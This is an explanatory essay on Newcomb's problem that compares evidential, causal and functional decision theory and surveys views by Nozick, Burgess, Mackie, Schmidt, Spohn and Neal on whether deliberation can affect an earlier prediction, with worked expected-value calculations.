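# Whether deliberating about a choice can affect an earlier prediction of it

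## The question, and Newcomb's problem as its test case

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. A predictor forecasts which of two options a person will take and acts on the forecast before the person chooses. Philosophers have argued since 1969, mostly about which option to take. The problem also raises the question of whether a person's thinking can affect a forecast that has already been made.

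Suppose a woman stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever she finds. Earlier, a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and left that box empty if it expected her to two-box. She knows all of this, and that the predictor is usually right.

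| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

At the moment she leans towards taking only the opaque box, but she hasn't decided, and she starts to worry about whether to keep thinking. If she does and ends up choosing both boxes, will it turn out that the predictor expected this and left the opaque box empty? Would the million be safer if she stopped thinking now?

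William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, David Kruskal of Princeton, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which started the philosophical debate. The columnist Martin Gardner presented it to readers of *Scientific American* in 1973, and the following year he printed Nozick's response to their letters in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Nozick returned to the problem in a 1993 book, as Schmidtz and Wright note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008).

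Nozick left open who the predictor might be. In Gardner's column he suggested a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to check a theory of human psychology. To stop people dodging the problem, he added a rule that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the chooser to decide by a random event, such as a coin toss.

### The order of events

The puzzle depends on what happens when. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells the order out:

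1. The predictor examines the chooser, and perhaps looks up her history (her age, her grades, where she was born).
2. The predictor makes its forecast and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. Nobody can change the contents later.
3. The chooser goes into another room, with pencil and paper and plenty of time, and deliberates.
4. She takes one box or both.

The predictor fixes the prediction after the examination and before the deliberation. From then on, nothing she does can affect the predictor's information or the boxes through ordinary causes. Neal insists that she have ample time to think after that point. If she did her thinking while the predictor was still watching, her thoughts might influence the prediction in an ordinary way, and there would be much less to be puzzled about. She may have thought about the problem before she arrived, as long as she can still reconsider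 and might reach a different conclusion.

Nozick reports in Gardner's column that some *Scientific American* readers would take both boxes if the predictor had made its forecast before they considered the problem, because their deliberations could not then affect it. If "affect" means "cause", and if nothing can cause what has already happened, they were right that their deliberations could not affect the forecast. But deliberations could be connected to the forecast without causing it, and the word "deliberations" is also imprecise.

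"Deliberating" can mean the fact that the woman stops to think instead of grabbing a box, the course her thinking takes, or the choice she ends up making. The course of her thinking includes her first inclination (the option she leans towards when she first sees the problem, before weighing any arguments), the arguments she remembers, and the point where she wavers.

The payoff table includes her choice, but not how long she thought or why she decided as she did. Still, a predictor might use facts about her thinking to forecast her choice. One person might lean towards taking one box, think for an hour, recall an argument of Nozick's and take both. Another might take both after five seconds. They make the same choice, but whether a predictor would have made the same forecast for each depends on what it uses, which could be personal history, a first inclination, a decision procedure (the rule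 or process that turns someone's beliefs and desires into a choice) or a full simulation of the person thinking.

The woman might be asking whether thinking at all makes an empty box more likely, whether moving away from her first inclination does, or whether her choice does, however she arrives at it. These questions can have different answers.

### Three ways for one thing to depend on another

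"Depend" needs the same care. There are three relations that people might have in mind when they say that the forecast depends on the choice:

- One thing depends causally on another when a change in the other would help bring about a change in it. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has a student who is likelier to pass her exam if she studies, and here the studying does the work.
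- One thing depends evidentially on another when learning about the other should change one's estimate of it. In an invented case from Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a gene gives people throat abscesses and also makes them chew gum, so a friend's gum-chewing is worrying news even though the gum itself protects the throat.
- Two things depend on each other subjunctively when both are results of the same function, so that they match for logical reasons whether or not either causes the other (this is roughly how *Cheating Death in Damascus* defines it). Two working pocket calculators both show 56 for 7 × 8, although no signal passes between them.

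Causing an outcome and being evidence of it often go together. The student's studying causes her to do better, and it is also evidence that she will pass. The hard cases are acts that are evidence of an outcome but have no causal influence on it, as with the gum.

In Newcomb's problem, the choice and the forecast are evidentially tied by definition, since a predictor who is usually right is one whose forecasts usually match people's choices. There is no ordinary causal tie from the choice to the forecast, because the forecast comes first. Whether there is a subjunctive tie depends on whether the predictor ran or modelled the same procedure that the woman is now using. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in *Functional Decision Theory*, makes that tie central to choosing well.

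### The evidential calculation

The predictor's accuracy, R, measures the strength of the evidential tie. R is the probability that the forecast was right, given the choice the person made. Neal assumes that R is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers.

Newcomb's problem requires a predictor that is accurate given the choice, which means accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers. High overall accuracy is not enough. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people two-box. A predictor that always forecast two-boxing would be right 95 percent of the time, but it would be wrong about every one-boxer, so none of them would find the million.

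In the running example R is 0.9, a figure that several philosophers have used. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should judge an act by how good one expects the outcome to be, given that one does it. The woman takes each option in turn, asks how likely each forecast would be if that were her choice, and weights the payoffs accordingly. Writing V for the value of an option under EDT:

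V(one box) = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000

With R at 0.9, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000. Two-boxing has an expected value of $101,000, of which $100,100 comes from the 10% chance that the predictor predicted her choice incorrectly and $900 from the 90% chance that it predicted correctly. According to EDT, she should therefore one-box.

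The predictor doesn't need to be anywhere near this good. The value of two-boxing simplifies to 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, so one-boxing has the higher value when

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

Collecting the R terms on the left gives 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, and so R > 0.5005.

| Accuracy (R) | V(one box) | V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
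| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A predictor very slightly better than a coin toss is enough. The threshold is so low because the big prize is a thousand times the small one. If it were only ten times the small one, Neal notes, R would have to be above 0.55. (All of this treats each extra dollar as worth the same to the chooser. Someone for whom the first few thousand dollars matter most would have a different threshold.)

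Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes, and he thought the problem was compelling only if the predictor was almost certain to be right. Neal thinks he was mistaken and that many people would still take one box. Both are guessing about other people's behaviour, but modestly accurate predictors are worth taking seriously because, at 0.6, EDT already puts one-boxing ahead by $199,000 in expected value.

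Using R raises a difficulty, because the 0.9 describes how the predictor does with choosers in general, and the woman knows a great deal about herself in particular. Neal therefore adds the condition that, given her choice, nothing else she knows should change her estimate that the forecast was right. His examples of what she might know include living in Paris, having a headache, feeling an initial inclination to take one box, and having just remembered Nozick's arguments for taking two. If the condition holds, she learns nothing about the forecast from her deliberation beyond what she learns from her choice. This is a strong condition, and she could not simply assume it if she found out that the predictor goes by first inclinations.

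### The causal calculation

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should judge an act by what one can expect it to cause. CDT and evidential decision theory both weight outcomes by probabilities that depend on the option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they differ in the kind of dependence, which CDT takes to be causal "rather than merely evidential".

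Let p be the woman's probability, before she acts, that the predictor expected her to one-box. Neither of her options can cause the forecast to have been one thing or the other, so the same p goes into both calculations. Writing U for the value of an option under CDT:

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever p is. The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the comparison. If the woman becomes more or less hopeful about the million as she thinks, both values change by the same amount, so the difference is still $1,000.

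She can reach the same answer without any probabilities. Either the million is in the box or it isn't. If it is, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. This is called the dominance argument. If one option is better in every state the world might be in, and her choice has no influence on which state that is, she should choose that option.

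Many of the *Scientific American* readers objected that dominance reasoning is legitimate only if each state is as probable given one act as given the other. That condition fails here, they said, because the million is much more likely to be there if she one-boxes. They also pointed out that one can sort the same four outcomes by whether the predictor was right. If it was right, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If it was wrong, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. Neither option dominates when the outcomes are sorted this way.

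Nozick considered and rejected this position in his original article, and in Gardner's column he repeats the case that changed his mind. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S had a gene that kills its carriers in their thirties and also gives them a bent for scholarship, and any child of S will have it. T did not have the gene. The man would be happier as an academic than as a baseball player, however long he lives. But he reasons that becoming an academic would show that he probably has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the man's choice of career changes only his estimate of who his father is. Nozick concluded that a correlation between the act and the state is not enough to set dominance aside, and that the act must influence the state.

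This is a good argument against the readers' general rule. It's less clear how far it applies to the boxes, and Nozick himself warned against settling a hard case by pointing to a similar easy one. At least one difference might matter, which is that the father's gene isn't a forecast of anything, while the predictor set out to forecast the decision the woman is now making and may have done so by examining how she makes decisions.

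Another argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up with more money on average. With R at 0.9, 90 out of 100 one-boxers leave with a million dollars, while 90 out of 100 two-boxers leave with $1,000. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to the magazine, replied that this compares the average payoffs of two groups, whereas a chooser needs to compare the payoffs open to one individual. By that standard, each two-boxer who found the opaque box empty did the best she could, since she would have got nothing by leaving the other box behind. Yudkowsky reports that causal decision theorists also say a predictor who pays people for being irrational doesn't make them rational. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about which comparison should guide a choice.

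Both sides can also accept that the box is filled or left empty before the choice, and that the choice doesn't affect what is in it. Someone who one-boxes on evidential grounds need only believe that taking one box would be good news about what is already there, and that such news should count in choosing. The two-boxer agrees that it would be good news but denies that it should count. So the number of boxes people take doesn't show what they think deliberating does to an earlier prediction.

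### How philosophers divide

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, including Newcomb's problem. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, of the 1,071 who answered that question, 39.0 percent accept or lean towards two boxes, 31.2 percent one box, and 30.8 percent fall under "other". (The figures add to slightly more than 100 because respondents could endorse more than one answer.) The remaining 714, two in five of the sample, skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with it to answer.

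Specialists lean much further towards two-boxing than the readers who first wrote to *Scientific American* about the paradox. Of the first 148 letters trying to resolve it, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, by Nozick's count in Gardner's column. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives 73 percent for two boxes and 21 percent for one among the 48 decision theorists in its target group. The letter-writers were volunteers and the decision theorists are few, so neither set of figures deserves much weight as a measure of opinion. Specialists might favour two-boxing because they have thought harder about the dominance argument, or because they learned the subject from people who already accepted it.

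## Whether deliberation can cause the prediction

Deliberation can cause a prediction if it happens before the prediction is made. Suppose the woman had heard about the boxes a month before the predictor examined her, thought hard about them and resolved to take only the opaque one. If the predictor noticed her resolve and filled the box because of it, her deliberation helped to put the million there. This is ordinary causation forward in time, which both one-boxers and two-boxers can accept.

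### Before and after the predictor has its information

In *The Newcomb Problem*, Burgess (2004) divides the problem into two stages. The first ends when the predictor has gathered the information it will use, which may be before the money goes into the box. If the chooser changes her mind after that point, even before the money is placed, she is too late to affect the prediction.

In the first stage, Burgess recommends committing oneself to one-boxing. A causal decision theorist can agree, since at this point a commitment can influence what the predictor finds. Let p₁ be the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing if she commits to it and keeps to it, and p₀ the probability if she doesn't commit and ends up taking both boxes. Then:

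U(commit) = p₁ × 1,000,000

U(don't commit) = p₀ × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Committing is better whenever it raises the probability that the box contains the million by more than 0.001. If the predictor is right about 90 percent of the people who commit and 90 percent of those who don't, and the commitment itself causes this difference, then committing has an expected value of $900,000 and not committing has an expected value of $101,000. These match the figures calculated using EDT for the choice at the boxes, but here they describe the effects of a commitment she makes beforehand.

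In the second stage Burgess recommends taking both boxes. He thinks that people who calculate otherwise are relying on evidence they don't have. The $900,000 figure for one-boxing assumes that the woman has taken one box, and while she is still deliberating she hasn't. On the evidence she does have at any given moment, two-boxing comes out ahead. (A defender of EDT would reply that hypothetical evidence is exactly what she needs.)

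By then only $1,000 depends on her. The other $1,000,000 depends on what the predictor learned in the first stage, so Burgess thinks the decisions that affect nearly all the money come early. Someone who reaches the boxes without having committed herself will probably leave without the million, and in his view she can blame only her own lack of preparation.

He allows that the predictor may foresee what people will think in the second stage, so resolving to take one box is unlikely to help the woman if she would change her mind as soon as she saw the boxes. She has to become someone who really will take one box, even though, by his own reasoning, taking both will be the better choice when the time comes.

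### Mackie's catalogue of explanations

The usual story of Newcomb's problem doesn't explain why the predictor is so often right. In a 1977 paper, "Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation", the philosopher J. L. Mackie went through possible explanations and asked what a player should do under each. The explanations differ in whether thinking in front of the boxes can affect whether the million is there.

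| Why the forecasts match the choices | Can thinking at the boxes affect the million? |
|---|---|
| Trickery: the million starts in the opaque box, and a hidden trapdoor removes it if the player goes for the other box too | Yes, by changing what she does |
| Backward causation: the choice causes the earlier forecast | Yes, if such causation is possible |
| Repeated play: the predictor learns from the player's choice in one round and uses it in the next | Not in this round, but it can in later ones |
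| Reading character: the predictor knows the player's psychology | No, though earlier thinking may have shaped her character |
| Hypnosis: the predictor makes the player choose as it forecast | No, because the influence runs from the predictor to her |
| Luck: the predictor has guessed well so far | No |

Nobody disputes that one-boxing is reasonable if there is trickery, backward causation or repeated play, because taking both boxes would then cause the player to lose a million. (In repeated play, this holds only while more rounds remain.) The standard problem excludes all three. The contents of the boxes are fixed, which rules out trickery such as a trapdoor. Nozick ruled out backward causation, and Neal adds that the chooser should care only about the money from a single episode.

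Hypnosis also makes the forecast match the choice, but here the forecast leads to the choice. The predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, then makes the player choose accordingly. A player who broke free of the hypnosis would do better to take both boxes, since doing so would not empty the opaque one. She would also do better to take both if the predictor had merely been lucky, because past correct guesses do not connect her choice to the contents of the box in front of her.

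A predictor who reads character is closest to the usual story. By the time the woman faces the boxes, she can't change what the predictor has read, but her thinking years earlier may have helped form her character. The useful thinking therefore happens in Burgess's first stage again. Mackie thought that if a player's earlier character determines her choice, it is pointless to ask what she should do now. According to Neal, Mackie softened this view for cases where character determines the choice less rigidly, so the predictor sometimes makes mistakes.

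Even in the rigid case, it doesn't seem to follow that the woman's deliberation has no effect on her choice. If her character leads her to weigh arguments and act on the result, weighing them is part of how her character produces the choice. Her deliberation can therefore cause the choice without causing the prediction.

Mackie concluded that no conceivable situation would fit everything people naturally take the story to include. Neal notes that the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez wasn't convinced Mackie had covered every possibility. For instance, a predictor might simulate the chooser's thinking, and the chooser might then have to consider whether she is the simulation.

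### Backward causation and Schmidt's dwarfs

Most philosophers follow Nozick in setting backward causation aside. Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, tried to show that it could happen without time machines or signals into the past. His story takes place in a deterministic universe, where the state of everything at one time, together with the laws of physics, settles what happens afterwards. It contains creatures called dwarfs, who are far smaller than the particles in human bodies and can measure those particles with extreme precision. The game goes like this:

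1. The dwarfs record the motions of all the human-scale particles on Earth. From these records they can predict events in atoms and molecules for the next 24 hours, and so can predict what a person will do.
2. Exactly 24 hours before the player's time runs out, they predict whether she will take a £1,000 cheque from the first of two boxes. They then write an amount on a second cheque, too tiny for any human to detect, and place it in the other box. The amount is £1,000,000 if they expect her to leave the £1,000 and £0 if they expect her to take it.
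3. The player finishes reading a note about the game and has one minute to decide.
4. If she leaves the £1,000 cheque, it burns up a minute after the deadline. She carries the other box to a bank, where the dwarfs replace the tiny cheque with an ordinary one.

The dwarfs can push human-scale particles only very slightly, so they need at least 24 hours and one minute to produce an effect that a person could notice. If they could do it faster, they could upset their own predictions. Because of the delay, any message telling the player what they wrote would arrive at least a minute after her deadline, which prevents a paradox in which she learns the prediction and then does the opposite.

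Schmidt grants that no matter or energy in the story goes into the past, and that an earlier arrangement of particles causes both the prediction and the choice. He still thinks that people living with the dwarfs would come to believe that players influence the tiny cheque, and that for ordinary human purposes they would be right.

One reason Schmidt gives is that the player leaves the £1,000 so that the dwarfs will have written the larger amount. Normally, if someone does one thing as a means to another, the first is a cause of the second. He also considers a version of the game in which tiny robots kill a dwarf whenever they predict that the player will take the £1,000. A player who knows this thinks about the dwarf and takes the money anyway, because he wants a new car. Schmidt expects that a court would convict the player of causing the death.

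The obvious objection is that the prediction and the choice match only because they have a common cause, an earlier fact that influences both. Schmidt replies that in a deterministic universe, any two events have a common cause in some earlier state of the universe. If that were enough to show that one event didn't cause the other, no event in such a universe would cause another.

This is a good reply to the general objection, but there is a more specific reason to deny that the player influences the cheque. If a visitor whose particles the dwarfs had failed to measure burst in and forced her to take the £1,000, the amount on the tiny cheque would stay the same, because the dwarfs worked it out from what they had measured, which didn't include her taking the money. A struck match, by contrast, lights a fire whether or not anyone expected it to be struck.

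Neal says that the scenario contains no backward causation in the ordinary sense. Schmidt accepts that a dwarf technician could describe the whole episode without backward causation, and he thinks which description to use depends on one's interests and purposes. He and Neal disagree mainly about whether a reliable match between choice and prediction should be called "causation" if people can use it as a reason for acting. If it should, then deliberation can "cause" an earlier prediction, but only in a sense that EDT already captures by calling the choice evidence.

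Neal also objects to the one-minute limit, which breaks his condition that the chooser have ample time. But he thinks the limit could easily be longer, and the timings in the story allow this. If the player had ten hours, the dwarfs could make their prediction 14 hours before she started thinking, and a message from them would still arrive a minute after her deadline.

Schmidt admits two other gaps in the story. He hasn't finished proving that creatures with all the necessary abilities could exist, even under Newton's laws, and physicists usually interpret quantum theory as indeterministic. These gaps matter more to whether the game could take place in the actual universe than to what the player's thinking would cause if it did.

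The dwarfs' advice in the story closely fits Burgess's two stages. The day before the game, the player writes to ask them for advice, and they recommend leaving the £1,000. They explain that this advice is useful only because they haven't yet made their prediction. Their letter can influence her choice, and they take the letter into account when they predict what she will do. They say that advising her would be futile once they have written the tiny cheque.

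### Whether the decision began before the prediction

Even if causes must come before their effects, a decision could cause the forecast if it began early enough. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, distinguishes the act of taking the boxes from the decision that produces it, which he defines as the whole state of beliefs, desires and intentions behind the act. The act comes too late to influence the predictor, but a decision that came before the forecast could cause both the forecast and the act. Someone who judges decisions by their effects should then decide to take one box, so Spohn claims that his argument stays within causal decision theory (CDT).

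Spohn compares two imaginary stories about smoking. In one, a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. A person who wants to smoke may as well do so, since abstaining won't change her genes. In the other, the desire itself causes cancer, whether or not the person smokes. A rational person would therefore avoid having the desire, and so wouldn't smoke. Spohn thinks the decision to one-box resembles the desire in the second story because it has an important effect besides the act it leads to.

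The difficulty is that the woman may not have heard of the boxes until she was standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along without knowing it, and that deliberating only reveals this commitment to her. He says people have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits that being committed without ever having considered the question sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

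The comparison between the polar bear question and Newcomb's problem looks weak. Most people would answer the question about polar bears at once, whereas philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for decades. Spohn himself was an ardent two-boxer from 1976 until a few years before he wrote the paper. If deliberation only reveals an existing commitment, it's hard to say which commitment it revealed to him.

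Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, avoid part of this difficulty by treating a decision as a process that takes time, which they compare to a golf swing. A golfer's follow-through happens after the ball has left the club, yet instructors insist on it because the body can't perform the first half of a good swing separately from the second. In their example, a golfer with an injured shoulder reasons that the rest of her swing can't affect the ball once she has hit it. If she has hit it well, stopping does no harm, and if she has hit it badly, continuing won't help. She therefore plans to go limp after contact, and she keeps hitting bad shots.

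On their view, a rational person's beliefs, desires and intentions fit together over time in a similar way. The process that ends with the woman's choice was already under way when the predictor examined her, and it influenced the prediction. They propose amending Spohn's account so that the common cause is the first part of the decision process instead of a finished decision.

They allow that she might change her mind several times after the examination. She might convince herself that she will take one box, infer that the predictor must have been convinced too, and then take both. But they say that even a last-minute change would have left signs beforehand, which a reliable predictor would have picked up. They make an exception for the case where a friend the predictor never examined replaces her at the last moment. The friend's decision has no connection with the prediction, so the friend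 should take both boxes.

Neal replies to both papers that people can reconsider a view and come to a quite different conclusion. This is a strong objection to the idea that deliberation only uncovers an existing commitment, but a weaker one to Viger and colleagues, who accept that people change their minds and claim only that the predictor can foresee the change.

The golf comparison is flawed because the follow-through doesn't move the ball. The injured golfer spoils her shot because she plans, before contact, to ease off. If she had swung normally and stopped because of a sudden pain just after contact, the ball would have flown as well as it does with a full follow-through. Similarly, what was going on in the woman's mind during the examination could influence the forecast, but what she thinks afterwards can't, even if we call it all one process.

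The earlier parts of the causal chain might not involve any deciding either. Viger and colleagues say that if the forecast was made in the remote past, only the very end of the chain would consist of the player's own mental states as she decides. They also accept that her final choice reveals what kind of person she is but doesn't cause the million to be there. Their case for one-boxing depends on the backtracking claim that the past would have been different if she had chosen differently. That claim is separate from the question of whether her deliberation caused the forecast.

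### A good disposition and a good act

One-boxers win more on average, and they sometimes taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers much as Bamberger did, that two-boxers like himself had no million to choose. He quotes the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who concluded that a good predictor can make irrational people rich by rewarding irrationality that it foresees. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, to avoid suggesting that the irrational act caused the reward.

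This reply distinguishes the disposition to take one box from the act of taking one box. The disposition is useful when a predictor examines people and pays those who have it. The act comes later, and according to Gibbard and Harper it costs the person $1,000. They illustrate this with a version in which the player sees what is in the opaque box before deciding about the extra $1,000. Viger and colleagues report that Gibbard and Harper imagine the people who find a million there and leave the $1,000 explaining that they wouldn't be millionaires if they were the sort who took it. That may well be true, but it is a reason to have the disposition when the predictor examines them, which has already happened by the time they choose.

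Lewis doesn't think the reply should convince one-boxers. He tries to construct a matching case against them, with a predictor that announces it will leave a million for anyone it expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standards. Such a predictor is impossible. If the announcement is credible, whichever choice earns the million is good evidence of getting it, so EDT recommends that choice. The predictor would then have to reward a choice that was both rational and irrational by EDT's standards. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that a predictor could knowingly leave rational people poor, while two-boxers can consistently accept it, and Lewis calls the result a standoff.

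Others find the two-boxers' answer unsatisfying. Spohn came to think that it sounded self-pitying, and Viger and colleagues say that rationality is doing whatever reliably gets the most money. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the later debate as a dialogue about which comparison of riches is fair.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) shows the gap between disposition and act more clearly than Newcomb's problem does. A billionaire offers someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money, which would be in her account hours before she was due to drink.

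By the afternoon she will have no financial reason to drink, since she will already have the money or not. She knows this tonight, which makes it hard to form the intention. Telling herself "I'll drink it" isn't enough if she also expects to reconsider after breakfast. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, takes both puzzles to show that someone can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it.

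Spohn thinks that she should form the intention and then drink. For him, being really decided includes refusing to reopen the question, so when the time comes she drinks without further thought. The toxin puzzle suits his account better than Newcomb's problem because the billionaire explicitly asks for an early decision, while the woman at the boxes may have had no reason to make one.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes this kind of commitment as turning one's future self into an automaton. He considers it uncontroversial that a person who knows about Newcomb's problem before the prediction, and who can bind herself to one-boxing, should do so. When she later takes one box, she will only be carrying out the decision she made earlier. So the commitment works by removing the influence that later deliberation would have had on her choice.

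Some people go further and suggest that everyone should adopt a one-boxing disposition now, in case they ever meet such a predictor. Schwarz objects with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon investigates what a person would do in the original problem. It puts $1,000 in a transparent box, and puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she would have taken both boxes in the original. It then offers her the two boxes. Everyone does best to take both this time, but doing so gets $1,001,000 for people disposed to two-box in the original problem and only $1,000 for people disposed to one-box. A person can't tell which disposition will earn her more without knowing which predictor she is more likely to meet.

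A reader of Schwarz's blog replied that the two cases aren't equally likely, because in everyday life people often offer opportunities to those they judge trustworthy, and hardly anyone rewards people for being untrustworthy. Schwarz answered that cases like these may look common only if we assume people care about nothing but money and similar payoffs. People also care about integrity, their reputation and one another, and someone who keeps a promise for those reasons may simply be doing what she prefers.

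## How a predictor could forecast a choice before it is thought through

A predictor could forecast the woman's choice better than a coin toss would by looking at what similar people have done, without knowing anything about her thinking. Most discussions of Newcomb's problem don't explain how the predictor works, but Neal describes in detail how a rich and unscrupulous person could build one today.

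### Forecasting from groups

A predictor that knew how often various groups one-box could use those rates to forecast the choice of someone it had only just met. Philosophy graduate students, for example, probably differ from other people, on average, in how much they like popcorn and how well they play backgammon, and Neal expects them to differ in how often they one-box too. The traits that define a group needn't influence anyone's choice. Being under 180 cm tall probably doesn't make people take one box, but shorter people are more often women, and women might choose differently from men.

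Neal's simplest example has two groups. The larger contains 80 percent of the population, and 5 percent of its members would one-box. The smaller contains the other 20 percent, and 55 percent of its members would one-box. For every 1,000 people, this gives:

| | Would one-box | Would two-box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Smaller group | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Everyone | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

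The obvious method is to forecast whatever most of a person's group would do. The predictor would then be right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (0.733) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (0.894). But Neal wants it to be equally accurate about both, so it has to get more one-boxers right at the expense of some two-boxers. It can do this by forecasting one-boxing for a few members of the larger group, picked at random, as well as for everyone in the smaller group. If p is the probability that it forecasts one-boxing for a member of the larger group, the two accuracies are equal when

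(110 + 40p) / 150 = 760(1 − p) / 850

This gives p = 0.139 and an accuracy of 0.770, the highest equal accuracy possible with these two groups. Treating both kinds of chooser alike reduces the number of correct predictions from 870 to 770 per 1,000 people. With R at 0.770, under EDT, one-boxing has an expected value of $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000.

Narrower groups should allow better forecasts, because people in the same group are more likely to make the same choice. Four yes-or-no traits make 16 groups, and 20 traits make more than a million. Nobody could observe enough people in each of a million groups, but a statistical model could use the combination of traits to estimate how likely each person is to one-box. The predictor could then sort people into a few bands by that likelihood.

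The predictor still has to find out how often each group one-boxes. Asking people isn't reliable, since they often don't do what they say they would. Neal's predictor instead recruits a sample from each group and convinces them that they are facing a predictor of a certain accuracy, perhaps by bribing others to pose as past players. From their choices, it works out the accuracy it could actually achieve. If this is not the accuracy it stated, it repeats the process with new people and a lower stated accuracy until the two match. It can then tell people its accuracy truthfully. Neal admits that the figures might never match at any accuracy above 0.5005, but he sees little reason for people to become less predictable when they hear that the predictor is less accurate.

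The deliberation of the people in the sample helps to cause these forecasts. They thought about the boxes and chose, and the predictor learned from their choices what to expect of similar people. The woman's own deliberation at the boxes can't contribute to the forecast, because the predictor has already made it.

### What the chooser must not know

Her choice can still be evidence of the forecast if Neal's condition about her other knowledge holds. With C for the forecast being right and B for everything she knows, the condition is:

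P(C | she one-boxes, B) = P(C | she two-boxes, B) = R

B includes the rules of the game, the value of R, and private facts such as whether she hated her decision theory course and how her deliberation is going. Her choice must screen all of this off from the accuracy of the forecast, meaning that once she takes her choice into account, the rest of B gives her no further information about whether the predictor was right.

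If she knows that she is in the smaller group and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in it, she knows that the million is in the opaque box. The forecast is then certain to be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both, so the condition fails. If she knows that she is in the larger group, she should assign a probability of 0.139 to the million being there, whichever option she takes. In both cases she learns nothing new about the opaque box from her choice, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both.

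Viger and colleagues begin their defence of one-boxing with a story that has the same problem. Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99 percent of the time, interviews two contestants on a game show. One is a single parent, who takes only the opaque box and wins the million. The other is a graduate student, whom Cassandra asks only whether she is a philosophy student. She is, and her classmates scoff at the parent for leaving $1,000 behind. She reasons that the money is already there or it isn't, takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

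Viger and colleagues think Cassandra should have taken one box. Neal replies that before choosing, she could have worked out that the opaque box was empty. Her classmates' reaction suggests that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, and she had no other evidence. So taking both got her $1,000 instead of nothing, and evidential decision theory would recommend that choice too.

The story also fits poorly with the view that Viger and colleagues use it to introduce, which is that a reliable predictor picks up signs of the process that leads to the choice. The student would have given Cassandra the same answer even if she had been the sort of philosopher who would take one box.

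Neal tries to repair the story by supposing that the student is new to philosophy, used to be a military intelligence officer, and hasn't heard what her classmates think. If she considers herself typical of philosophy students, her own choice is evidence of what most of them do, and so of what Cassandra expected. But she might think her background makes her unusual. Cassandra could be right about 99 percent of philosophy students without knowing what the few former intelligence officers among them will do.

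### How ignorance restores the condition

Now suppose the woman knows all the figures in the two-group example but doesn't know which group she is in. This would be odd if the groups depended on height or birthplace, but not if they depended on brain volume or a gene variant. Before she chooses, the probability that she is in the smaller group is 0.2. If she one-boxes, it rises to 0.733, because 110 of the 150 one-boxers are in that group. The probability that the million is there is then

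0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770

If she two-boxes, the probability that she is in the smaller group falls to 90/850, or 0.106, and the probability that the million is there becomes

0.106 × 1 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.230

The forecast is therefore right with probability 0.770 whichever option she takes, as the condition requires. Her choice is evidence of which group she belongs to, and the forecast depends on that group.

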